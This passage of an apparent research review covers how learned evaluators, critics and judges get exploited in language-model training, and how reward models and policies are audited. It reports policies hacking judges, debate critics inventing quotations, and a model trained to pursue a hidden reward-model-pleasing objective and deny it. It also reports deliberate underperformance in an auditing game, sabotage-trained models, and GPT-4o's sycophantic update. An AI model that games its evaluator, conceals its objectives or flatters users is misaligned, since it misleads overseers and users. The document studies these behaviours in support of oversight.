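The errors were strongly correlated across passes. About two-thirds of the flawed proofs accepted in a single pass were also accepted in all eight. The same correlation kept the rule from rejecting most of the sound proofs. The test was small, so a difference of eight points amounts to at most seven or eight proofs.

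Using different models for the passes could reduce the correlation but may not remove it. In Zhou's experiments, a panel of judges from three model families unanimously accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

Kong and colleagues also trained their verifier with a meta-verifier, gpt-oss-120b, which could read an expert's analysis of each proof. With the analysis, the meta-verifier agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. When the same model verified proofs by itself, it rejected only 38.7% of the flawed ones. DeepSeek's meta-verifier had no expert analysis, so we can infer little about its reliability from the 96.7% agreement rate.

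Adding the meta-verifier's grades to the reward raised the share of flawed proofs the verifier rejected from 67.3% to 72.1%. On the benchmark, strong models also appear to reach right verdicts for wrong reasons. Over a larger set of 888 proofs, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the flawed ones, but only 55.1% for reasons that matched the expert's.

### Training against an opponent

Another approach is to give the judge a counterargument. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue before a judge and each is rewarded for winning. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind on difficult competition-style mathematics problems. ("RLAIF" is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward.)

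One policy served as both generator and critic. The generator wrote a solution, and the critic read it and argued that it was wrong. A weaker judge then read both texts and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic received the rest, so a six-to-two vote for the generator gave them 0.75 and 0.25. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training and could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The policy, a model of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash class, started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

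Kenton and colleagues knew the right answers but used them only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed 2.1 points of a 4.7-point gap, or about 45%. Its effect after accuracy peaked may matter more in practice. Accuracy stayed close to its peak with debate, but fell with the judge alone even as the reward kept rising. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so a method that doesn't require stopping at the right moment is valuable.

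Training with the judge alone produced solutions with obvious tricks, such as comments that imitated the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Training with debate didn't produce this imitation, though solutions still contained shortcuts and occasional claims that a problem was flawed.

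To keep debate stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and trained the generator on only half of each batch. Slower training could itself delay hacking, so the critic may not account for all of the difference.

However, the critic seemed to need training. In preliminary runs with fixed critics, results were similar to or worse than those with the judge alone.

### The critic also hacks the judge

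In early experiments without length limits, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favor wordy arguments. The generator's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues therefore penalized critiques that exceeded a limit, which they varied between 50 and 150 words. They did not limit the length of the critic's reasoning, which was hidden from the judge.

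Even the shorter critiques weren't always honest. One version of the critic's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it earned reward only from votes against the solution. It often confirmed correct solutions early in training but rarely did so late in training. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. Letting the generator reply raised accuracy nearly to that of the normal judge with one critique. Preliminary runs with the normal judge showed no benefit from a reply.

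The word limit fixed a known exploit, but it also leaves the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to hacking by the critic unless developers restrict the players.

The researchers also tested whether a critic could learn to help the judge if its reward depended on the correct answer. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions as correct or incorrect, it learned to do so accurately. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict, it improved only slowly. So the critic can learn to recognize errors but still have trouble convincing the judge of them.

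In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they tolerate false arguments from the critic because they keep only the generator's first solution after training. They compare the critic to a defense attorney who makes the best case regardless of guilt. This works as long as the critic's false arguments don't teach the generator to write worse solutions, which they did before the word limit.

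They also conjecture that strong optimization against any fixed provider of reward, "no matter how intelligent", will exploit its flaws unless something in training prevents it. Every policy they trained against a judge alone hacked the judge, which supports the conjecture for judges of this kind. But the conjecture is false for some fixed rewards, such as a correct answer key. Their judge also stayed fixed during debate. Only the critic changed, and its training exposed the judge's bias toward long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect people to write the debate rules, audit the results and revise the protocol instead of grading outputs themselves.

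### Which critics help a weak judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied the narrower question of whether a critic helps a judge label a stronger model's answers correctly. They trained no models. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the model that wrote the answer argues for it unopposed. Their critic could agree or disagree with the answer.

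The table shows the change in macro-F1, which measures labeling quality and weights correct and incorrect answers equally. The tasks were programming problems and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Change with debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
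| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

(With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair was 7.3 points.)

In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's claims without checking them. Adding a critic also made these judges verify the answer less often.

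Where debate helped, it reduced the judge's false-positive rate by 7 to 10 points and barely changed how often the judge rejected correct answers. Reducing false positives is more useful for training than reducing false negatives, because a false positive reinforces a bad answer. A single critique provided almost all of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

A developer could test for these two conditions before training by comparing the critic with the judge on labeled examples and seeing whether the judge checks the critic's claims. But five pairs are little evidence for a general rule. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the critic's advantage from general capability, and their summary post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describes the result as a capability threshold for the judge. The test also uses a fixed set of answers, so a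 critic that helps there might still fail once a policy adapts to it, as the fixed critics in Google DeepMind's preliminary runs did.

### A critic whose claims something else can check

The debate critic can win with a false claim if the judge believes it, because nothing else checks the claim. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by having an outside validator check every claim. The critic reads an output and names one thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a date in a biography or an input that would make a program fail. The validator looks up the fact on Wikipedia or runs the program on that input. If the critic is right, it earns 1 and the policy, the model that wrote the output, earns 0. If the critic is wrong, the rewards are reversed. The critic and the policy both keep training.

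A critic that can locate likely errors saves a lot of checking, and it becomes more useful as errors get rarer. Before training, an eight-sentence biography by Qwen3-8B contained about 34 facts, of which 12 were wrong, so checking one at random would find an error 35% of the time. After training, about 3 of 27 facts were wrong, so a random check would find an error only 11% of the time.

With RLAC, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% but called the validator about 439,000 times, compared with 77,000 for RLAC. Training with a scalar reward model reached 72.3%.

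When Wu and colleagues kept the critic fixed, the policy learned to avoid its criticism. In programming, the share of the fixed critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the share stayed above 39% when the critic kept learning. In a biography experiment with a smaller model, the policy trained with a fixed critic had a slightly higher share of correct facts (82.5% versus 81.7%), but it did so by writing less. Its biographies contained about 18 correct facts each, compared with nearly 22 for the policy trained with a learning critic.

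The arrangement depends on the validator. When Wu and colleagues replaced its results with random ones, the policy ended up slightly less accurate than before training. The validator also supplied the final accuracy figures for the biographies, so any systematic error in its fact-checking would affect both training and measurement. Looking up facts also can't settle subjective questions, such as whether a list of career ideas is inspiring.

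### Renewing an evaluator with a little expert feedback

For tasks like that, developers can have experts grade a small number of new outputs during training and use their comments to update the evaluator. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested this on short stories by Qwen3-8B and alignment research plans by Claude Haiku 4.5. The evaluator started from the same model as the policy. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1 or 4.5, stood in for the expert.

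They first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores to see how much it could improve. They then measured how much of that improvement other evaluators could recover, and how many fewer expert grades those evaluators needed.

| Evaluator | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Same model as the policy, no updates | 8% | 39% |
| With grading rubrics rewritten during training | up to 35%, about 50 times fewer grades | about 35%, about 30 times fewer |
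| Retrained on a small amount of feedback | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Retrained on more feedback | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

The first rewrite of the rubrics helped with the stories, but later revisions added little. For the research plans, rewriting the rubrics was no better than leaving the evaluator unchanged. Changing the evaluator's parameters worked much better.

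The expert's written comments also mattered. For the story task, Ye and Benton trained an evaluator only on the expert's numerical scores, using as much data as the best evaluator had. Each update brought its scores back into line with the expert's, but within 200 steps the policy was exploiting it again. An evaluator trained only on the comments did as well as one trained on both comments and scores with the same amount of data.

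These results have the usual weakness of a reference judge. The expert was a model, Opus, and its scores were also the measure of success, so "100%" means that Opus rated the policy's outputs as highly as those of a policy trained directly on its scores. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice, and training runs with identical data sometimes differed considerably.

### Why a moving evaluator is harder to audit

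An exploit spreads only if it keeps earning reward for long enough. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, a pattern with an exposure of 4.6 needed about 60 steps to take hold. An evaluator that learned to reject it after 30 steps could stop it, while one that changed every 500 steps would probably be too late. Ye and Benton updated their best evaluators every 250 to 800 steps, which was frequent enough because those evaluators were hard to exploit. It wasn't frequent enough for the evaluator trained only on scores. They also found it difficult to undo the damage once a policy had started exploiting its evaluator.

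The same changes make the evaluator's scores harder to interpret. In the RLAC biography experiment, the policy's average reward rose to about 0.81 with the fixed critic but only to about 0.6 with the learning one. Someone comparing the two reward curves would prefer the first run, although its critic had become easier to avoid. Test results also depend on timing. The evaluator that was trained only on scores agreed well with the expert right after an update, so an auditor who tested it then would have missed how quickly it failed.

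Progress in debate training is also hard to measure because the generator's and critic's rewards add up to 1. If the generator wins half of its debates throughout training, both players may be improving equally fast, or neither may be improving. Kenton and colleagues tested this by matching generators with critics from slightly earlier or later in training. Against the same critic, later generators did better until about 40% of the way through training, while critics improved for roughly the first 25%. Developers can run this kind of test only if they save versions of both players throughout training.

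An auditor of DeepSeek's system would have to go back even further. From the second round on, each verifier started from a model that combined the previous round's verifying and proof-writing abilities, and in the last two rounds earlier models also supplied the new labels. If the final verifier accepts a certain kind of flawed proof, the cause could be an expert's mistake in the first round, a flaw that an earlier verifier missed, or a tendency it picked up from being trained to write proofs.

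## Audits of reward models and of the models they trained

Tracing a fault back through several generations of models is slow, and it fails if nobody kept the older versions. An auditor can also examine the finished models to find out what an evaluator rewards or what a policy learned in training.

### Scoring every one-word answer

An auditor can have a scalar reward model score every possible short answer to a question, then sort the answers by score. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this with ten open reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. The tokens include whole words, word fragments, emoji and bits of computer code. There are about 128,000 in the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 models and about 256,000 in that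 of Google's Gemma 2.

All ten reward models were built on either Gemma or Llama. Nine were among the top 20 on RewardBench, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters, but their rankings differed a great deal. Two came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, yet the one built on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest and the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest. The lowest-scoring responses were mostly slurs and words for violence for the Gemma model, and mostly broken code for the Llama model.

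Christian and colleagues compared the models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.55 between reward models, so two models ordered about 78% of pairs the same way. It averaged 0.29 between the models and the website's users, who ordered about 65% of pairs the same way. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first. Another ranked "Sports bra" first, and ArmoRM, which Razin and colleagues used as the true reward in their experiments, ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first.

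Several biases appeared in many of the models:

- Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. For the "greatest thing" question, this held in five of the ten models even after the researchers controlled for how positive each word was.
- Most models made finer distinctions among positive words than among negative ones. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed on average, though only five models showed the reversal clearly.
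- The models gave low scores to some names of social groups. The website's users ranked "Black people" at about 200 out of more than 7,300 items, while the models' average rank was 6,591.

The last comparison has some weaknesses, since the website's users aren't a representative sample and saw pictures along with the names. But a longer search on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model also found "Jews" in some of the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" questions. Low scores on both suggest that the model penalizes the word itself. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear disproportionately in the rejected responses of safety datasets, but they couldn't confirm this because the developers had documented their training data poorly.

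### What one-word answers leave out

An auditor who scores the whole vocabulary is certain to find the highest-scoring single token for a question, such as "LOVE", without having to guess which answers to try. This is a stronger guarantee than most audits give. An audit of false-positive rates, for example, covers only the patterns on the auditor's list.

Scoring every possible answer guarantees finding the highest-scoring one, but this is practical only for one-token answers. Gemma's vocabulary allows about 65 billion two-token answers and about 10⁵⁴ ten-token answers, so an auditor has to search among them instead of scoring them all. Christian and colleagues adapted an algorithm that attackers use to get past models' safety training. It swaps one token at a time to raise or lower the score, and it may miss the true maximum.

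Many of the patterns in the one-token scores reappeared in the longer answers. Meaningless strings of code, for example, scored low on both the "best" and the "worst" question. The researchers treat this as preliminary evidence that one-token findings carry over to longer text. But a word's score could change a lot with the text around it. The Gemma model gave "LOVE" a score of 4.6 by itself and 9.0 with a pair of asterisks on each side, which is how chatbots mark bold type. For "What is the worst thing ever?", one of the highest-scoring texts began "PHD HERE" and ended "This famous response WINS!" The policy that Liu and colleagues trained also earned high grades with text that praised its own answer. A policy under a KL penalty would be unlikely to produce this exact text, but its high score shows that the reward model favors claims of authority and success.

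### Values from the starting model

The split between "love" and "freedom" was systematic. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), the same group tested the ten reward models on 54 versions of the question. They sorted the answers with a dictionary that psychologists use to identify words about individual achievement ("agency") and relationships ("communion"). Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than those built on Gemma did. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama models.

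The original Llama and Gemma models show the same difference in the probabilities they give these words, before any reward training. To see whether preference data removes the difference, the researchers trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed at first, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. The two models came close together only with roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000.

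Comparisons between career lists probably contain little information about whether freedom matters more than love. Where the data don't settle a question, the reward model can keep whatever tendency it started with. If a Llama policy mentions freedom often after training against a Llama reward model, the reward model's grades may have encouraged this, or both models may have had the tendency from the start. An auditor has to compare the policy with its own earlier version to distinguish these explanations.

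### Finding biases in longer responses

Researchers have begun to automate the search for biases in how reward models score ordinary responses. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) have a language model propose possible biases in plain words and refine them over several rounds. The method recovered known biases and found new ones. Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favored responses with redundant spacing or made-up content. The main argument for automating the search is that it can find biases few people would think to test for, such as the preference for redundant spacing. But because a language model proposes the biases, the search could miss one that language models have trouble describing.

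*RewardExplainer*, which tests explanations by editing responses, identified six potential biases in a 7-billion-parameter reward model from only 50 pairs of responses, including preferences for prestigious-sounding language and for putting numbers on uncertainty. Stating uncertainty in numbers is often good practice, so a person still has to decide which of these preferences are faults. After the researchers retrained three reward models to resist the biases they had found, the models scored higher on two tests of such weaknesses and about the same on JudgeBench.

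Other studies examine a reward model's internal activations. *SAFER* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites these activations as a combination of a few features that people can often interpret. The paper compares the features active in the chosen and rejected responses of a safety dataset to find those related to safety. Unlike one-word scoring, this method works on text of any normal length, but the meaning of each feature is an interpretation that must be tested separately.

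One way to test whether a feature affects a reward model's scores is to change the feature and compare the scores before and after. A reward model's last layer, the reward head, computes the score as a weighted sum of its inputs. In a simplified case, one input tracks correctness and has a weight of 1, and another tracks confident tone and has a weight of 0.5. A correct but cautious answer, with values of 1 for correctness and 0 for tone, scores 1.0. A wrong but confident answer, with values of 0.2 and 2, scores 1.2. Setting the weight on tone to zero changes the scores to 1.0 and 0.2, so the correct answer now scores higher.

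A real model spreads tone over many numbers, so researchers first have to find the combination that tracks it. *BiasReducer* (2026) learns these combinations and then edits only the reward head, choosing which biases to correct for each new dataset. It raised scores on three benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points, averaged across five reward models.

Such edits don't work for every bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five strong reward models and found that preferences for length, agreement with the user and overconfidence remained despite earlier attempts to remove them. They also found preferences for the writing styles of particular models and for a certain order of answers. A linear change inside the model, like the one in the simplified case, worked against some of these biases but not others. A linear edit can cleanly remove a preference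 for confident tone only if the model represents tone separately from correctness.

### A blind audit of a trained policy

An audit of a policy is hard to evaluate because nobody has a complete list of what the policy learned from its evaluator. If auditors find nothing, they may have missed something, or there may have been nothing to find. Researchers avoid this problem by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking auditors who don't know the objective to identify it.

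The best-known experiment of this kind, run at Anthropic, is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a language model to exploit 52 fictional biases of reward models. For example, if the training documents claim that reward models prefer career advice that mentions the weather, the model learns to mention the weather in its career advice, although no real evaluator has rewarded it for this. The experiment therefore models a policy that tries to please its evaluator in general, including in ways that no user would want. The researchers then trained the model not to admit that it behaves this way.

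Four teams of people then audited the model, and three identified the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Two techniques in the original experiment avoid the model's usual role as an assistant. In one, the auditor has the model write the user's next message. In the other, the auditor removes the chat format and has the model continue plain text. Both may work because the training against confession mainly covers what the model writes as an assistant.

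The result shows that people can find a hidden objective even in a model that has learned to conceal it. However, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) report in *Diff Mining* that the effort took tens of researcher-hours and that one team still failed. In a related game, auditors examined three normal models and two that deliberately did badly on certain tasks, and they classified only one of the five correctly.

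### An open copy of the same model

In December 2025 Anthropic published a copy of the experiment's model, built on Llama 3.3 70B, and its training data. The model learned first from invented documents about the biases, then from preference optimization that rewarded exploiting them, and finally from practice in resisting interrogation. Simple methods that relied only on questioning the model didn't reveal its objective. A feature related to reinforcement learning in the model's internal activations became active when the model was exploiting one of the biases. The researchers didn't run another game with human auditors, so they don't know whether this clue would have helped anyone who didn't already know the objective.

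*Split Personality Training* (2026) repeated one of the simple questioning tests on this copy, and the model admitted to exploiting reward models in 0% of cases. Reading its outputs doesn't help much either, because someone who sees career advice that mentions the weather has no reason to connect it with a reward model. In this respect, the planted biases are harder to find than natural ones such as flattery and excessive length, which an experienced auditor would check first.

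Kocher and colleagues got further by comparing the model with its version from before the extra training. They pass the same ordinary web text through both models, record which tokens the training has made relatively more likely at each position, and count which tokens they record most often across all the text. For example, a model trained on documents about baking cakes gives "cake" a higher score than the earlier version does, even in the middle of unrelated text. On models with hidden biases, one pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases, without anyone deciding in advance what to look for. An auditor would still have to work out the bias from these tokens and confirm it with other prompts.

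### How much depends on the way the habit was planted

AuditBench tests auditing methods on many models instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They planted each behavior in two ways, with documents that describe it or with conversations that demonstrate it. They also trained the models not to confess, using two methods, for a total of 56 models. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each audit, and the audit counted as successful if any of them was right.

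The table shows the success rate over all the models for some of the tools.

| Tool given to the agent, besides ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the model's answer begins, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an existing automated auditor, Petri | 30.9% |
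| Shifting the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

Without the helper model, the three best tools were no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well. In two-thirds of the runs where it could continue plain text, it never tried to. The honesty tool did harm because the altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those faults. The agent also sometimes failed to use good evidence. For the model that faked programming solutions, a sparse autoencoder found features related to programming competitions, but the agent asked general coding questions and never tested for the fakery.

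How a model had learned its behavior affected the agent's success rate at least as much as the tools did. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of audits on the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. On that group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

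The model in the blind audit had learned about the biases partly from documents, which may have made its objective easier to find. A policy trained against a real evaluator gets grades on its own outputs and no description of what the evaluator prefers, so its training is closer to learning from demonstrations. Sheshadri and colleagues add that all their models come from narrow extra training, which changes a small and recognizable part of a network. A habit that spreads gradually through a long reinforcement learning run may leave weaker traces. But ordinary policies haven't been trained to hide their habits, so an auditor may be able to see many of them in normal use.

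### What access an audit needs

The audits described so far cover either an evaluator or a policy. The ten reward models came without the policies that developers may have trained with them, and the planted biases were not those of any real evaluator. To audit a whole system, an outside auditor would have to show that the evaluator favors some habit, that the policy acquired the habit during training, and that the evaluator's grades caused this.

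The table lists the access behind the methods in these studies.

| Access | Use in an audit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's scores for any text | Search for answers it overrates | Christian and colleagues (2025) |
| The evaluator's weights | Find and edit the features that affect its scores | Fein and colleagues |
| The evaluator's starting model | Separate inherited preferences from learned ones | Christian and colleagues (2026) |
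| Control of the policy's raw input, without the chat format | Get around training against confession | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Token scores from the policy before and after training | Find out what training changed | Kocher and colleagues |

An outsider who can only chat with a model has none of these. Christian and colleagues noted in 2025 that no major laboratory had openly released a reward model, so they studied models from smaller developers.

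The auditor also needs the evaluator's training data, because testing the evaluator can show that a bias exists but not where it might have come from. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined flattering, wordy and vague responses. These features had a correlation of +0.36 with the preferences of trained models but −0.12 with those of people. In the data behind widely used reward models, the researchers found patterns in the chosen and rejected responses that could have taught the models to rely on such features.

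Auditors may also need to know where a model works. For another blind game, Anthropic trained three models that sabotage work inside the company, for example by deleting data, but generally behave normally elsewhere. An auditor who tested such a model only with ordinary conversations would probably miss the sabotage.

An auditor who wants to connect a policy's habit with the evaluator's grades needs records of every output, its grade, any written reasons, the grading instructions and the versions of both models. Suppose that around step 600, a policy begins to open its career advice with a compliment. The auditor looks at earlier groups of eight responses in which two had a compliment and six didn't. If the two had an average advantage of +0.3 and the six −0.1, training was reinforcing the responses with compliments. Those responses might have earned higher grades because they were longer,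 so the auditor deletes the compliments and has the saved evaluator grade the responses again. If the grades drop, the compliments themselves were earning reward.

The records are small compared with the evaluator. If a run has 1,000 training steps, with 8,192 outputs per step and 500 words of reasons per output, the reasons total about 4 billion words, or roughly 25 gigabytes of text. One saved copy of a 70-billion-parameter evaluator takes about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

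When a system includes a critic, the auditor has to run the saved critic on the edited response before the evaluator can regrade it, because the old critique might have attacked the compliment and would then no longer fit. In a system with a meta-verifier, the auditor also needs the meta-verifier's grades from the evaluator's training, since the evaluator may have been trained on them to overlook the compliment.

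## Reports from systems in use

Most of what outsiders know about learned evaluators in commercial training comes from the companies themselves, because outsiders rarely get the training records. The companies' reports cover larger systems than most experiments do, and some describe failures in detail. But a developer chooses which failures to publish and seldom repeats a training run with only one thing changed. Its reports can therefore show that a failure is possible, but usually not how common it is or what caused it.

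### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

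OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the same week, saying that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer, called this post "relatively thin" but welcomed the much longer one that followed on May 2.

OpenAI says in the longer post that it trains its models on several reward signals at once. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed how the model remembers users, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

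OpenAI doesn't say what the primary signal was or how it turned clicks into rewards. Users can't click on the thousands of responses that a policy generates during training, so presumably a model had to predict their reactions, which would make it a learned evaluator.

### How useful signals can fail together

A calculation with invented scores shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail in combination. A user asks for career advice, and the policy is equally likely to write a candid list or a flattering one. The primary grader gives the candid list 0.8 and the flattering list 0.5. A second grader, which predicts clicks, gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the second grader has a weight of w and the first has the rest, the candid list leads by

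0.3 × (1 − w) − 0.4 × w = 0.3 − 0.7w

The lead disappears when w reaches about 0.43. The table shows the share of flattering lists after training, using the KL formula with a penalty of b = 0.05.

| Weight of predicted clicks | Candid list's lead | Flattering lists after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.2% |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 7.6% |
| 0.50 | −0.05 | 73.1% |

Suppose two changes each move a quarter of the total weight toward predicted clicks. Either change alone raises the share of flattering responses to about 8%, which a team might accept in a model that users prefer. Adding the two effects gives a forecast of about 15%, but a model with both changes flatters 73% of the time. The click predictor may still be useful for other responses, since, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

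Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether this is what happened to GPT-4o. The company calls its explanation an "early assessment", and its posts report no training runs that isolate the effect of each change. Testing every combination of three changes would take eight runs. OpenAI also says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

### Why the tests didn't stop the release

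Before the release, OpenAI's tests on fixed datasets generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new model and compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, although sycophancy wasn't one of the things they were checking for. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive reactions from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

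The A/B test was a poor check on this change because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers, and usage, while the new reward signal also came from clicks. If users tend to approve of flattery, both the reward and the test score rise. Liu and colleagues had the same problem when their evaluator and their reference judge both approved of a policy's refusals. The expert testers could have caught the error because they weren't measuring user approval, but their doubts were hard to quantify.

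OpenAI has since said that it will block launches over problems in areas such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good, and that it will add sycophancy tests to its release process.

### A judge that never saw the reasoning

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the Indian company Gnani.AI, gives far more numbers. It describes a model for English and eight Indian languages. The company trained the released version with verifiable rewards and tried a learned judge only on a separate, unreleased version.

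The judge started from a 26-billion-parameter Google model. It reads two responses, reasons about them, scores each for helpfulness and must rank one above the other. In training, a correct ranking added 4 points to the reward, inaccurate scores reduced it, and a verdict that a program couldn't read reduced it by 8 points. The penalty for inaccurate scores mattered because all the sampled judgments ranked the same response higher in 78% of groups, and the judge would have learned nothing from those groups with the ranking reward alone. The finished judge scored 90.8% on RM-Bench, compared with 87.3% for a judge with 235 billion parameters.

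Gemini Flash, another Google model, supplied the preference labels for Indian languages. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't validated the judge against people's preferences in those languages.

To train the policy, Raj and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt and arranged them in a ring, so that the judge compared each response only with its two neighbors. This took 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed for every pair, and each response appeared first in one comparison and second in the other. The judge received only the final responses, not the hidden reasoning that the policy wrote before them, and the length of that reasoning began to drift. They tried three ways to control it.

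| Length rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Bonus for the shortest reasoning | Mean length fell from 6,020 characters to zero |
| Target length, enforced from both sides | Reasoning became 60% shorter, and the policy lost more than 25 points on AIME, a mathematics competition |
| Penalty only above a generous limit | Adopted |

Under the first rule, the judge's score improved while the reasoning disappeared. When the shortest reasoning earns a bonus, a policy can keep gaining by writing less, whatever the current average length, until there is nothing left to cut. The judge's grades counteracted this only if shorter reasoning led to final answers that the judge graded lower. Under the third rule, the policy gains nothing by shortening reasoning that is already below the limit.

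The researchers say that the third rule preserved quality as the judge measured it. This is weak evidence that the remaining reasoning is useful, because the judge's score had also not fallen when there was no reasoning.

### What the policy gained and lost

Training against the judge improved the policy on tests with known answers, by 13.2 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and 8.8 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. These scores, like the experts' grades for contest proofs in DeepSeekMath-V2, don't come from the evaluator used in training.

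The policy's F1 score fell by 24 to 38 points on tasks that call for a short answer taken from a passage. F1 measures how many words the response shares with the correct answer and penalizes extra ones. The policy usually still found the answer but now gave it in a sentence. If the answer is "Chennai", that word alone scores 100, while a ten-word sentence containing it scores about 18.

The damage to translation was more serious. When translating into English, the policy often just copied the source text, and the share of its output in the Latin alphabet fell from 98.6% to 24.5%.

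Fixed rules can cause similar losses. When asked these short-answer questions in Indian languages, the company's released model answered 91.7% of them in English, up from 8.7%, because no rule required the answer to be in the requested language. So the losses in both versions may come less from the kind of grader than from skills that the reward left out.

To repair the version trained against the judge, Raj and colleagues trained it on its predecessor's probabilities for each next word. This recovered 81% of the losses across six benchmarks and kept about three-quarters of the gains in code and mathematics. The repair also had drawbacks, including a drop of 4.8 points on school mathematics in Indian languages.

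### A 70:30 mix that became 80:20

Before settling on this repair, Raj and colleagues tried to prevent the losses by mixing two sources of reward. The judge graded 70% of the prompts, and programs with known answers graded the other 30%. But the training software, like the DAPO recipe, discards a group when all 16 responses get the same reward. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance of this is

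p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶

The chance is about 0.003% for a problem that the policy solves half the time and 44% for one that it solves 95% of the time. The policy almost always solved or almost always missed about 40% of the problems in the pool.

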